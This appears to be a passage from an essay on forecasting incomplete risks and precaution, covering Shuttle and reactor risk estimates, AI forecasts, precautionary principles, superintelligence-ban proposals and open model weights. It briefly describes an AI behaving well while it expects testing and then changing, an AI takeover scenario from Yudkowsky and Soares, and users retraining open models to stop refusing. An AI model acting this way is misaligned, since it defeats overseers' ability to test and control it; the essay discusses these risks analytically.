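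NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two Shuttles, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. If management's figure had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been less than one in a million. If the risk had been 1 in 100 per flight, the chance would have been about 39%.

Feynman found several bad arguments behind the low figure. One, in a NASA document, was that because the Shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". He asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. Managers also treated past success as proof of safety. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, in one case by a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. But the designers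 had not intended the rings to erode at all. Feynman wrote that if a crack runs a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) uses 30 years of flights to estimate the Shuttle's risk at each stage. The risk barely fell over the first 25 flights and fell significantly only after events such as the two accidents had shown what needed fixing. Hamlin put the risk of losing the Shuttle on its first flight at 1 in 12. At that rate, the chance of completing 24 flights without a loss, as NASA did before Challenger, is (11/12)²⁴, or about 12%. NASA's managers had probably been lucky and taken their luck as evidence of safety. However, no one could have calculated Hamlin's estimates in 1981, because they rely on what later flights revealed.

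Feynman also roughly estimated the risk from problems nobody had found yet. The main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of operation, 13 times in the first half and three in the second. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so that is one surprise per engine in 500 missions. A mission uses three engines, but some failures would be survivable, and he concluded that unknown problems alone ruled out a risk below about 1 in 500 per mission.

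Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) tried to turn an allowance for unknown and underappreciated risks into a rule in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*. They compared several systems' total risk early in their history with the part that came from known causes.

| System | Total early risk as a multiple of the known risk |
|---|---|
| Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets | about 10 |
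| Space Shuttle, before its 25th flight | about 5 |
| American Atlas rockets | about 3 |
| American Delta rockets | about 1 |

Soviet engineers developed the Molniya and Soyuz rockets in a great hurry. Delta's designers started from an older rocket, Thor, which had failed in five of its first ten launches, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. The pattern supports Downer's view that small changes to a familiar design bring fewer surprises.

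An analyst could use such multiples to adjust her estimate for a new system, which is better than assuming that she has missed nothing. But multiplication can't correct an estimate of zero, such as the known risk in 1930 that a refrigerant would damage the ozone layer.

### The reactor safety study

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the chance of a core melting at one in 20,000 for each year an American reactor runs. Nobody had attempted such a complete calculation before. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, a history from the American Nuclear Society, quotes an official named Hanauer who wondered beforehand, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

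Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) reviewed the study in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. According to a summary by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, the reviewers couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were confident that the margins of error were much too small. Harold Lewis, who led the review, repeated this on television in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* and also commended the study's methods. The reviewers were harsher about the study's executive summary, which played down the uncertainties and, as the NRC recorded, lent itself to misuse in arguments about reactor risks.

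Science Applications, Inc. defended the study in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, but accepted the complaint about its error bars, which it concluded were too small by a factor of 13. It also concluded that the study had most likely overstated the average risk by a factor of 12.

By 2014, reactors worldwide had run for about 15,000 reactor-years and had three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Benjamin and colleagues calculate that this is one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the study's figure. Three accidents are too few to establish the rate with much confidence. Even if the study's figure had been exactly right, there would have been about a 4% chance of three or more. The study also concerned American reactors, and Chernobyl's was a different, Soviet design.

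A risk analysis can get the number of accidents roughly right while leaving out much of what will go wrong. Benjamin and colleagues classify only Fukushima as the result of a known risk. At Three Mile Island, inadequate instruments misled the operators, a possibility the study had not allowed for. At Chernobyl, the operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses did not yet include.

### Forecasts about AI

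Forecasters have both overrated and underrated AI. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though he added it might take ten. In 2025 Steve Lohr of *The New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, and that many of them used AI in their work. Hinton told Lohr that his 2016 statement had been too broad and that he had meant only the reading of images. He believed he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

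A forecaster could be right about what a technology will do and still be wrong about how it will affect jobs. *The Evolving Role of the Radiologist* (Dhanoa, Dhesi and colleagues, 2013) reports that radiologists observed in Vancouver spent about 36% of their time reading images. If AI took over all of that work, the same number of scans would need 64% as many radiologists. But if cheaper and faster scans led doctors to order 56% more of them, and the rest of the radiologists' work grew in proportion, the hospitals would need as many radiologists as before.

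The opposite error shows up in forecasts of what AI can do. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament that included subject experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in earlier contests. The institute checked the early results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, and the experts 24.6%.

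These four misses are weaker evidence than they look, because one mistake about the general pace of AI would produce all of them. The participants also did not always underestimate progress, since they overestimated it for some technologies meant to fight climate change.

Mathematicians were surprised too. In 2024 Terence Tao said that the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, would probably "resist AIs for several years at least". In July 2025 Epoch AI, the organisation behind the test, added a harder section called Tier 4, on which the best score was then about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version by September 2026.

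Longer-range forecasts are harder to judge. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Forecasters have underestimated AI before, so these dates may be too late. But the answer depends on the last occupation in which AI reaches this level, and that could take a long time even if AI progresses rapidly in mathematics.

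Unlike a test score, which has a fixed definition, a social effect depends on prices, laws, habits and how people respond to the forecast. A country that had followed Hinton's advice would now have a shortage of radiologists and might have turned to AI out of necessity, which would have made his forecast look better. The philosopher Carissa Véliz gives a similar example in the podcast conversation *Prophecy* (Véliz and Green, 2026). If many companies screen job applicants with much the same algorithm and it rejects someone everywhere, that person stays unemployed, and the companies can claim that the algorithm was right.

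Harm from a technology is mostly a social effect in this sense. Someone who had correctly predicted the Tier 4 score would have known that the next purchasing agent would probably be smarter, but not whether nurses would stop reading labels because of it.

### Whether forecasters can improve

Some people doubt whether a single event, such as a country leaving the eurozone, can have a probability. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) describe this dispute, which resembles Knight's worry about the manufacturer whose situation is too unlike any other to be grouped with it. In practice, one forecaster's predictions can be checked as a group even if no two of the events are alike. If she gives a 70% chance to each of 200 unrelated events, about 140 of them should happen.

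Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²,

where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The formula therefore punishes a forecaster who is overconfident, but it also punishes one who hides behind a vague answer.

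From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament on world politics. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team. They improved their volunteers' scores by giving them a short course in probability, letting them work in groups, and putting the best forecasters together. Tetlock was already famous for showing how poorly political experts predict, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate forecasters' skill.

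AI systems have recently caught up with the best human forecasters. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (Agence France-Presse, October 2026) reported that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) found a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points in spring 2025.

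In all these contests, somebody has to write the questions first, and nobody can write a question about a harm that no one has thought of. Forecasters also improve by finding out whether they were right, which takes a day for a forecast of rain but several decades for a forecast about a slow poison. So the evidence of improvement is strongest for harms that someone has already named and that will show up soon.

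### Whether "nobody can know" is itself overconfident

Véliz goes further than most critics of prediction, holding that the future is unwritten and that nobody knows what is ahead. She also suspects that powerful people who claim to know the future are often promoting one that suits them, which is a good reason to ask who benefits from a forecast.

However, this is too strong as a general claim about knowledge. Air currents are a standard example of something hard to predict, yet American weather forecasters were well calibrated by the late 1960s. Their stated chance of rain for the period just ahead differed from the actual frequency by an average of only three percentage points. Their forecasts for later periods were somewhat worse, but still far better than guesses.

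The cases of CFCs and the Aloha Airlines accident support the claim that nobody can list every harm in advance. But the records of insurers, weather forecasters and driverless taxis show that people can still say something reliable about how much harm to expect. A critic who treats the first two cases as proof that they can't is overrating what she knows.

Inferring that the unknown harms must be large would also be overconfident. Feynman could estimate the rate of future surprises in the Shuttle's engines because he had a record of past ones. Without such a record, ignorance doesn't justify a high estimate any more than a low one.

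### Doubt as a way to delay

In 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that the average male smoker was nine to ten times as likely to develop lung cancer as a non-smoker, and a heavy smoker at least 20 times as likely. Tobacco companies kept insisting for decades that the connection was unproven. One of them, Brown & Williamson, described the strategy in a 1969 internal memo: "Doubt is our product".

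The tobacco companies sounded humble when they called for more research and warned against hasty conclusions. But any doubt that remained in 1964 about the exact size of the risk made no practical difference, because cigarettes were dangerous whether the average male smoker's risk of lung cancer was nine times a non-smoker's or ten. Uncertainty about the size of a harm is a reason to delay only if some of the plausible sizes would change the decision.

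Sincere doubters also apply the same standard of evidence to both sides. The tobacco companies demanded proof beyond question that smoking was dangerous but accepted much weaker evidence that it was not. If the hospital's software supplier argues that one overdose proves nothing about its agent, the owner can ask how many overdoses would count as evidence, and whether the supplier was equally cautious when it advertised 3,000 clean orders.

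### Caution, or wider ranges in both directions

Being humble about a forecast means allowing more room for both good and bad surprises. Taleb doubts that people can predict the most important events. In *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to *The Black Swan*, he advises people to make themselves robust to bad surprises and expose themselves to good ones, rather than be cautious everywhere. For instance, they can do research in which they have little to lose and much to gain.

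Whether a wider range favours caution depends on how much harm the extremes would do. Suppose the owner thinks the next saline shortage is equally likely to last six days or ten. Her ten-day reserve covers both. If she admits that she knows less and widens the range to two days or 14, she has an even chance of four days without saline. She should keep a larger reserve, even though the average shortage she expects is still eight days.

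The same admission can be a reason to try something new. Suppose a program for planning glove orders costs $10,000 a year and should save about that much. If the saving is equally likely to be $9,000 or $11,000, the chance to try the program and keep it only if it pays is worth an average of $500 a year, before the cost of the trial. If the saving is equally likely to be nothing or $20,000, that chance is worth $5,000 a year. The owner knows less about the program in the second case but has more reason to try it, as long as she can cancel and nothing worse than a wasted fee can happen before she does.

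## What incomplete knowledge implies for banning a technology and for accepting it

The fact that nobody can foresee all of a technology's effects does not by itself justify either banning it or adopting it. People who want a ban often conclude from this fact that the technology is too dangerous to try, while people who want to adopt it often conclude that trying it is the only way to learn.

### Three demands that sound alike

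The hospital's owner might hear three demands from her staff. A nurse wants her to use the purchasing agent but make sure it never harms anyone. A ward manager wants her to leave it off until the software company shows that it is harmless. A pharmacist wants her to get rid of it even if the company shows that.

The nurse is asking for the impossible, because the owner would have to foresee and block every scenario that ends in harm, including those her safeguards create.

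No amount of testing can meet the ward manager's demand, so the agent would stay off for ever. Orders without dangerous mistakes can lower the upper limit on the rate of such mistakes but never bring it to zero, and a mathematical proof can't rule out harms that nobody has specified. The pharmacist therefore gets the ban she wanted without having to argue for it, even though the ward manager's demand seems more reasonable because it gives the company a condition to meet.

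The ward manager could avoid this by relaxing her standard and asking only for evidence that the agent injures fewer patients than the clerks did. The company might be able to supply that.

Some organisations have explicitly asked for proof of harmlessness. The Sierra Club's *We support the precautionary principle* (2001) puts the burden of proof "as to the harmlessness of the activity" on whoever proposes an activity that may threaten health or the environment. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), quotes US Senate testimony in which the president of Friends of the Earth called for stopping activities that risk significant damage "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Taken literally, both demands would mean total prevention for a wide class of technologies. But the Sierra Club probably has a looser standard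 in mind, because it also campaigns for solar power, and nobody has proved that solar panels are harmless.

The pharmacist doesn't need a complete list of scenarios. If p₁ is the yearly chance of one scenario and x₁ is the damage it would do, the expected harm from all scenarios together is

p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … ≥ p₁x₁,

because further scenarios can add harm but can't take any away. Suppose the agent saves the hospital $200,000 a year, and that other hospitals' records show one fatal heparin overdose for every 50 years of use. If the owner would spend $12 million to prevent a death, this scenario alone costs $240,000 a year. She has a good reason to switch the agent off, however many scenarios she has missed.

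However, she can't list all the agent's benefits either. It might one day spot a contaminated batch that every clerk would have missed. From incomplete lists, she can work out only the least harm and the least benefit to expect. To be sure that a ban is right, she would have to show that the least harm outweighs the greatest possible benefit, and to be sure that acceptance is right, that the least benefit outweighs the greatest possible harm. She can't show either, because she can't work out the greatest possible harm or benefit from incomplete lists.

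A regulator may be able to find a limit on her losses elsewhere. If she bans the agent for a year and can then lift the ban, she loses at most a year's benefits. If she can undo anything the agent might do, she loses at most the cost of undoing it.

### Weak and strong precaution

Most treaties and laws require less than total prevention. Many rely on a precautionary principle, a rule for acting against a possible harm before anyone has proved it will happen.

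The *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains a weak version of the precautionary principle. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, it rules out "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This would have been a good answer to the tobacco companies' calls for more research, but it does not specify which measures a government should take.

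The *Wingspread Statement*, from a 1998 meeting in Wisconsin of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, is stronger in two ways. It applies to any threat of harm to health or the environment, even minor or temporary harm. It also puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead, though it doesn't specify what they must prove.

Sunstein borrows a list of four precautionary principles from Richard Stewart, another legal scholar. The mildest resembles the version in the Rio Declaration. The next limits an activity to somewhat below the level at which anyone has found harm, and the third requires the best available technology. The strictest bans any activity that might do substantial harm unless its supporters can show that it poses "no appreciable risk". A company could meet even this standard, since a risk can be too small to matter without being zero.

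Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends shifting the burden of proof to firms because it makes them research the risks of their products. Without a rule like this, a firm may benefit from not investigating, since unstudied risks won't delay a sale.

### Risks on every side

Sunstein accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle, which he considers close to truisms. He argues against a strong version that calls for regulating any possible danger to people or nature, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He objects that this version forbids every option, including doing nothing.

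Banning or delaying a technology can also cause harm. A country that bans nuclear power, for example, may burn more coal. A regulator that demands years of extra tests protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good ones from them. When the American government tried to ban asbestos, some of the likely substitutes were also known to cause cancer. If the hospital's owner rules out anything that might kill a patient, she can't use the agent or a clerk, and she can't leave the storeroom empty either.

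Sunstein also discusses a proposal to tighten the American limit on arsenic in drinking water. It would have cost a little over $200 million a year and saved between five and about 110 lives a year, so the cost of saving one life could have been anywhere from about $2 million to $40 million. Even this wide range leaves out a side effect that worried the head of the American environmental agency. Some water companies might close because of the cost, and their customers would then dig wells with even more arsenic.

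In his view, the strong principle seems to give guidance only because people look at one risk at a time. They notice new dangers more than familiar ones, and they feel a loss more keenly than a missed benefit.

This is a decisive objection to the principle as Sunstein defines it, but the Wingspread Statement doesn't quite fit his definition. It requires people to examine "the full range of alternatives, including no action", which would include the coal and the asbestos substitutes. The objection shows that banning something can be dangerous, but it doesn't support new technologies in particular, because allowing them can be dangerous too.

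The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a different argument against precaution in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter written days after the accident at Three Mile Island. He argued that people learn mainly from mistakes, so a rule that forbids any trial without a guarantee against error also forbids learning. Such a rule would have blocked the steam engine. The rule also doesn't make people safe, because ruling out hypothetical harms one by one uses up money and skill that they will need when something unexpected happens.

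Wildavsky preferred what he called resilience, the capacity to overcome difficulties after they occur. He would guard against only the most likely or most dangerous harms and rely on variety to cope with the rest. A country with several sources of energy can manage if one fails. For the same reason, he would have wanted to limit nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the industry.

Aloha Airlines flight 243 fits Wildavsky's argument well. The accident killed one person, and engineers learned from it how short cracks can join up, which helped protect everyone who flew on similar aircraft afterwards. But the lesson was useful only because there were other aircraft and people left to fly them. The abstract of his later book, *Searching for Safety*, grants that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

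### When there is no second trial

Some harms leave nobody able to learn from them. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) base their version of precaution on this point in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They use the mathematics of ruin, which insurers developed to study losses that put a company out of business. A gambler can try to win back his losses only while he has money left to bet.

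Suppose that each use of a technology has a chance p of causing ruin, independently of the others. The chance of ruin at some point in n uses is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which gets closer and closer to 1 as n grows. With p at one in 10,000, the figures are as follows.

| Number of uses | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | about 10% |
| 10,000 | about 63% |
| 30,000 | about 95% |

Anyone who accepts the first use of a technology because the risk is small has the same reason to accept the next one. Taleb and colleagues conclude that policymakers should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. They confine this rule to harm that could spread through a whole system and never be undone, such as human extinction. For harm that stays in one place, they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

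One response to incomplete knowledge is the claim that scientists can tell whether a harm could spread by studying how the parts of a system connect, even if nobody knows what the harm would be. On this view, a regulator would need to know only whether a harm could spread.

The mathematics is correct, but it assumes that the risk doesn't fall quickly with experience. If the first use has a 1% chance of causing ruin and each later use is half as risky as the one before, the total risk never reaches 2%, however many uses there are. Experience can lower the risk because people can learn from near misses, even though they can't learn from ruin itself.

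Taleb and colleagues also treat the loss from ruin as infinite, so any chance of ruin, however small, outweighs every finite benefit. But going without a technology may also carry a small chance of ruin, perhaps from a pandemic that the technology would have stopped. Both options then have an infinite expected loss, and the calculation can't rank them. This is Sunstein's objection in mathematical form. One could instead choose the option with the lower chance of ruin, but that requires estimating the probabilities, which the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

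Whether to ban or accept a technology also depends on which risks count as genuine. Taleb and colleagues put genetically modified crops under their rule and nuclear energy mostly outside it, and plenty of people would do the opposite. They reject the argument that a technology is safe because it hasn't caused ruin so far. Yet they treat natural variation as safe because the Earth has survived it for three billion years, "otherwise we would not be here". That weakens the Earth's survival as evidence, since anyone alive to check the record was bound to find that the Earth had survived.

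Trial and error still doesn't work for harms that nobody would survive. But someone who opposes a technology because of such harms has to show that it makes them more likely than going without it would.

### Planning for the worst case

The philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a "heuristic of fear", which gives pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports the objection that people who systematically discount good news will form a distorted picture of the world, and their decisions may do more harm as a result.

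People deciding whether to ban or accept a technology can keep their beliefs calibrated and change how much evidence they require before they act. Criminal courts do this when they acquit a defendant who is probably guilty. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) applies the idea to AI. The more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price uses the accident rate of commercial flying, roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species. It isn't clear what the equivalent of one flight would be for AI.

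The philosopher Jeroen Hopster points out that defenders of precaution generally require a catastrophe to be at least minimally plausible, a condition Henry Shue called the "anti-paranoia requirement". Without it, anyone could block any technology by making up a disaster.

Some philosophers have turned to decision theory for a more exact rule. The best-known candidate, maximin, selects the option with the least bad worst case and requires no probabilities. It can be absurdly cautious. If one option is worth either 6 or 7 and another is worth either 5 or 15, maximin selects the first, even if the second is almost certain to be worth 15.

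Another rule, minimax regret, is based on how much worse off people might be than if they had chosen differently. An example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson shows that it can contradict maximin. A lake is dying, and scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would save it. The death of the lake counts as −12, and the chemical's side effects on animals that drink the water count as −5.

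| Choice | If the chemical saves the lake | If the lake would recover anyway | If the lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the chemical | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin recommends doing nothing, because the worst outcome of doing nothing is −12 and the worst outcome of adding the chemical is −17. Minimax regret recommends adding the chemical, because that could leave people at most 5 points worse off than doing nothing, while doing nothing could leave them 7 points worse off than adding it. Each rule has defenders who consider it the true form of precaution.

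The philosopher Stephen Gardiner avoids maximin's absurd results by applying it only when nobody has a reliable idea of the probabilities and people care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. The other options must also have worst cases that are both realistic and unacceptable. He has in mind decisions like buying fire insurance.

Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that these conditions make the decision easy. Hardly anyone opposes a cheap precaution that is sure to prevent a catastrophe, and people usually argue about expensive or risky ones. Steel's own version has two tests for these harder cases. The rule used to justify a precaution must not also rule it out, and people should choose the least costly of the precautions that pass.

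Suppose the owner's rule is to stop using anything that could cause an overdose. She would have to switch off the agent, but she also couldn't go back to the clerk, who could misread a label, so the rule fails the first test. A rule against anything that causes more overdoses than the clerk did would pass. If requiring a pharmacist to approve injectable drugs prevents those overdoses, the second test favours this requirement over a ban because the requirement costs less.

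This answers Sunstein better than Gardiner's conditions do. It helps less with harms nobody has thought of, because the owner can check a precaution only for side effects she knows about.

### Proposals to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a call to prohibit AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names the political strategist Steve Bannon as a signatory. The statement's page later showed more than 71,000 signatures.

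The institute gives the full text in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Under the proposal, governments would lift the prohibition only with strong public support and a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The organisers want people to go on developing AI tools, so they aren't calling for total prevention of harm from AI.

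The statement amounts to a permanent ban if "safely" means that no harm can follow, because scientists will never agree that this condition holds. They might agree if it means something like the safety of modern airliners. The statement doesn't define the word or specify who would decide that a consensus exists. A 2026 declaration, *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats the demand with one word changed, so that scientists would have to agree that superintelligence "can" be developed safely. This condition is easier to meet, because a safe method might exist even if some companies didn't use it.

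Other campaigns ask for more or less than this. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to act without waiting for another warning. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* calls for a global slowdown through international agreements.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case for a ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They argue that developers cannot choose exactly what goals an AI system acquires in training. They conclude that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would have goals that conflict with human survival and be capable enough to achieve them. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) quotes a similar passage from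 MIRI's account, in which such an AI wipes out humanity "either directly or as a side-effect of other operations".

This argument does not depend on knowing all the effects of superintelligence, because it rests on one very broad scenario. If that scenario is likely enough, the others hardly matter. Incomplete knowledge counts against the near-certainty in the book's title, because it is hard to be so sure about machines that nobody has built. But a government would not need near-certainty to ban superintelligence, and many people would support a ban if they thought the chance of extinction was 5%.

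The main dispute is over how plausible the scenario is. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risks from AI and found that many made bold claims with little support. Some assumed, for example, that machines would become conscious. Bareis and his colleagues consider such futures impossible to prove or disprove, and want regulators to pay more attention to how companies and governments use AI now. Their criticism applies less well to Yudkowsky and Soares, whose argument doesn't depend on machines being conscious. And if Price is right, lack of proof is a poor reason to ignore a danger this large.

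Both sides can accept Gardiner's conditions that the probabilities are unreliable and that extinction is unacceptable. They disagree about his other conditions, that the threat is realistic and that people can reasonably care little about the gains they would miss. Someone who thinks ordinary AI tools will cure most diseases would expect to lose much less by forgoing superintelligence than someone who believes only a superintelligence could do it.

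Steel's first test raises a further problem, because enforcing a ban could also be dangerous. If governments threatened war against any country that broke the ban, a rule against risking catastrophe might forbid the ban as well as the technology. The ban's supporters would have to show that they could enforce it at much lower risk.

### What full acceptance takes for granted

People who accept a technology outright either think they know its risks or expect to repair any harm as it appears.

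Knowing a technology's risks in advance would require a complete list of scenarios or a reliable upper limit on the total risk. The hospital's owner has such a limit for common mistakes but not for very rare disasters.

Repairing harms as they appear does not require predicting them, but it assumes that people will notice unforeseen harms, survive them and be able to reverse them.

The history of CFCs gives this view some support. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, and scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover in the second half of this century. But nobody noticed the danger for more than 40 years, and luck played a part in how bad it became. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than the chlorine in CFCs. He thought that if industry had developed bromine compounds instead, a catastrophic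 ozone hole would have appeared everywhere, in every season, by the 1970s.

The last assumption did not hold for asbestos. By the time governments acted on the evidence that it causes lung disease, many workers had already inhaled fibres that a ban could not remove from their lungs.

The investor Marc Andreessen comes closest to full acceptance. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which Oldenburg and Papyshev analyse, he claims that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology creates. Even if he is right in the long run, a solution does not help people who are harmed before it arrives. His claim also assumes that someone will survive to find it.

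### The case for going ahead

Most defenders of rapid adoption make weaker claims than Andreessen. The policy analyst Adam Thierer argues for "permissionless innovation", which means allowing people to try new technologies by default and dealing with problems later, unless someone can make a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm. The philosopher Max More proposes a "proactionary principle", under which governments should assess risks openly, match restrictions to the likelihood and size of the harm, and give what people lose through a restriction as much weight as the harm it might prevent.

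More's last point is important because nobody can list all the harms of going without a technology either. These harms are also harder to see. When a patient dies from a new drug, the medical record mentions the drug, but a patient who dies because a drug arrived three years late looks like any other victim of the disease. If nobody ever develops the drug, even historians will not know whom it would have saved.

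Still, this doesn't make going ahead the safe choice, because neither unknown benefits nor unknown harms are evidence of whether a technology is worth having.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a more detailed case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations take a long time to change how they work. They agree that AI's risks are very difficult to establish before people use it, and therefore conclude that governments should rely mainly on resilience, which for them includes preparing in advance to limit the damage.

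Many of the measures they favour, such as early warning systems, compulsory accident reports and legal protection for whistleblowers, would help whether or not AI turns out to be as dangerous as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies. Such restrictions would be hard to enforce, and if thousands of products relied on the same model, an attacker could exploit a single flaw in all of them.

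Narayanan and Kapoor accept AI only with some restrictions. They support regulating it where mistakes could have serious consequences, and they approve of the limits on automated trading that followed a sudden stock market crash in 2010.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues harmful goals of its own, a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that research could settle the matter. The paper compares it with an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. The comparison is useful but limited, because astronomers can watch an asteroid without bringing it any closer. If the only way to find out how a superintelligence behaves is to build one, the answer could come too late to prevent the harm.

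Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an AI would have to prove itself on less important tasks before anyone trusted it with critical ones, and that a dangerous system would fail before it got that far. A careful organisation would work this way. The hospital's owner also started with less important tasks, letting the agent order gloves and bandages. Because those orders went well, she stopped the pharmacist's checks on heparin. An AI that recognises tests could also behave well until it no longer expected to be tested.

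### Acne cream and model weights

An AI that prescribes acne creams from a short list is a good candidate for trial and error. Its makers can't foresee every mistake. It might mistake another skin condition for acne or overlook an allergy. But a patient will usually notice a rash within days and can stop using the cream. Banning the service until someone proves it harmless would mean banning it permanently, and patients whose acne went untreated as a result could be left with permanent scars.

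Even here, some harms would be hard to notice or reverse. Doctors advise against certain acne creams during pregnancy. Antibiotic creams can encourage resistant bacteria. No single patient would see this happen, and it would matter more if the AI treated millions of people. Steel discusses a similar case, antibiotics before surgery, and insists that the decision should take resistance into account even when the doctor is thinking about infection. The makers could reduce both risks by leaving antibiotics off the list and referring pregnant patients to a doctor. That would give up much less than a ban and be safer than letting the AI prescribe without limits.

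Publishing the weights of a very capable AI model is much harder to defend. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. Once people have downloaded copies, the developer can't recall them, correct a fault in all of them or see how people use them. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. If someone discovers a year later that the model can help design a pathogen, the developer can only warn people.

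Publishing a model lets outside researchers examine it, helps small companies compete with large ones, and lets people use it to defend their own computers. For these reasons Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour open models, while admitting that such models might make a superintelligence harder to control. In case AI develops differently from what they expect, they advise governments to be ready to change course. But a new policy would only affect future releases, because a government can't recall a model that people have already copied.

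Publishing the weights is therefore riskier than withholding them, because the developer can't take them back if publishing turns out to be a mistake. If withholding them turns out to have been too cautious, the developer can publish them next year, and the world has lost a year's benefits. This difference is a strong reason to wait when the worst plausible use could kill thousands of people, but a weak one for a small model that can do little more than summarise emails.

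Delaying the release of an AI model has limits as a policy. Thieves might steal the weights, and a few companies might use the delay to gain power that nobody can later take away. If a rival has already published an equally capable model, withholding this one prevents very little harm.

Other developers are also making the same choice. If 20 companies each publish a model with an independent 1% chance of leading to a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Each company could still truthfully call its own release 99% safe.

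## The Collingridge dilemma and how it differs from the problem of incomplete knowledge

Delaying a model's release by a year helps only if someone learns something useful in that year and can still act on it. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, wrote that people can control a technology in its early stages but don't yet know enough about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it. However, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that many writers on responsible innovation cite this passage but engage little with the rest of his work.

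The dilemma has four premises.

1. Early on, nobody knows enough about a technology's harms to justify controlling it.
2. Early on, changing or stopping it is cheap.
3. Later, its harms are apparent.
4. Later, changing or stopping it is costly and slow.

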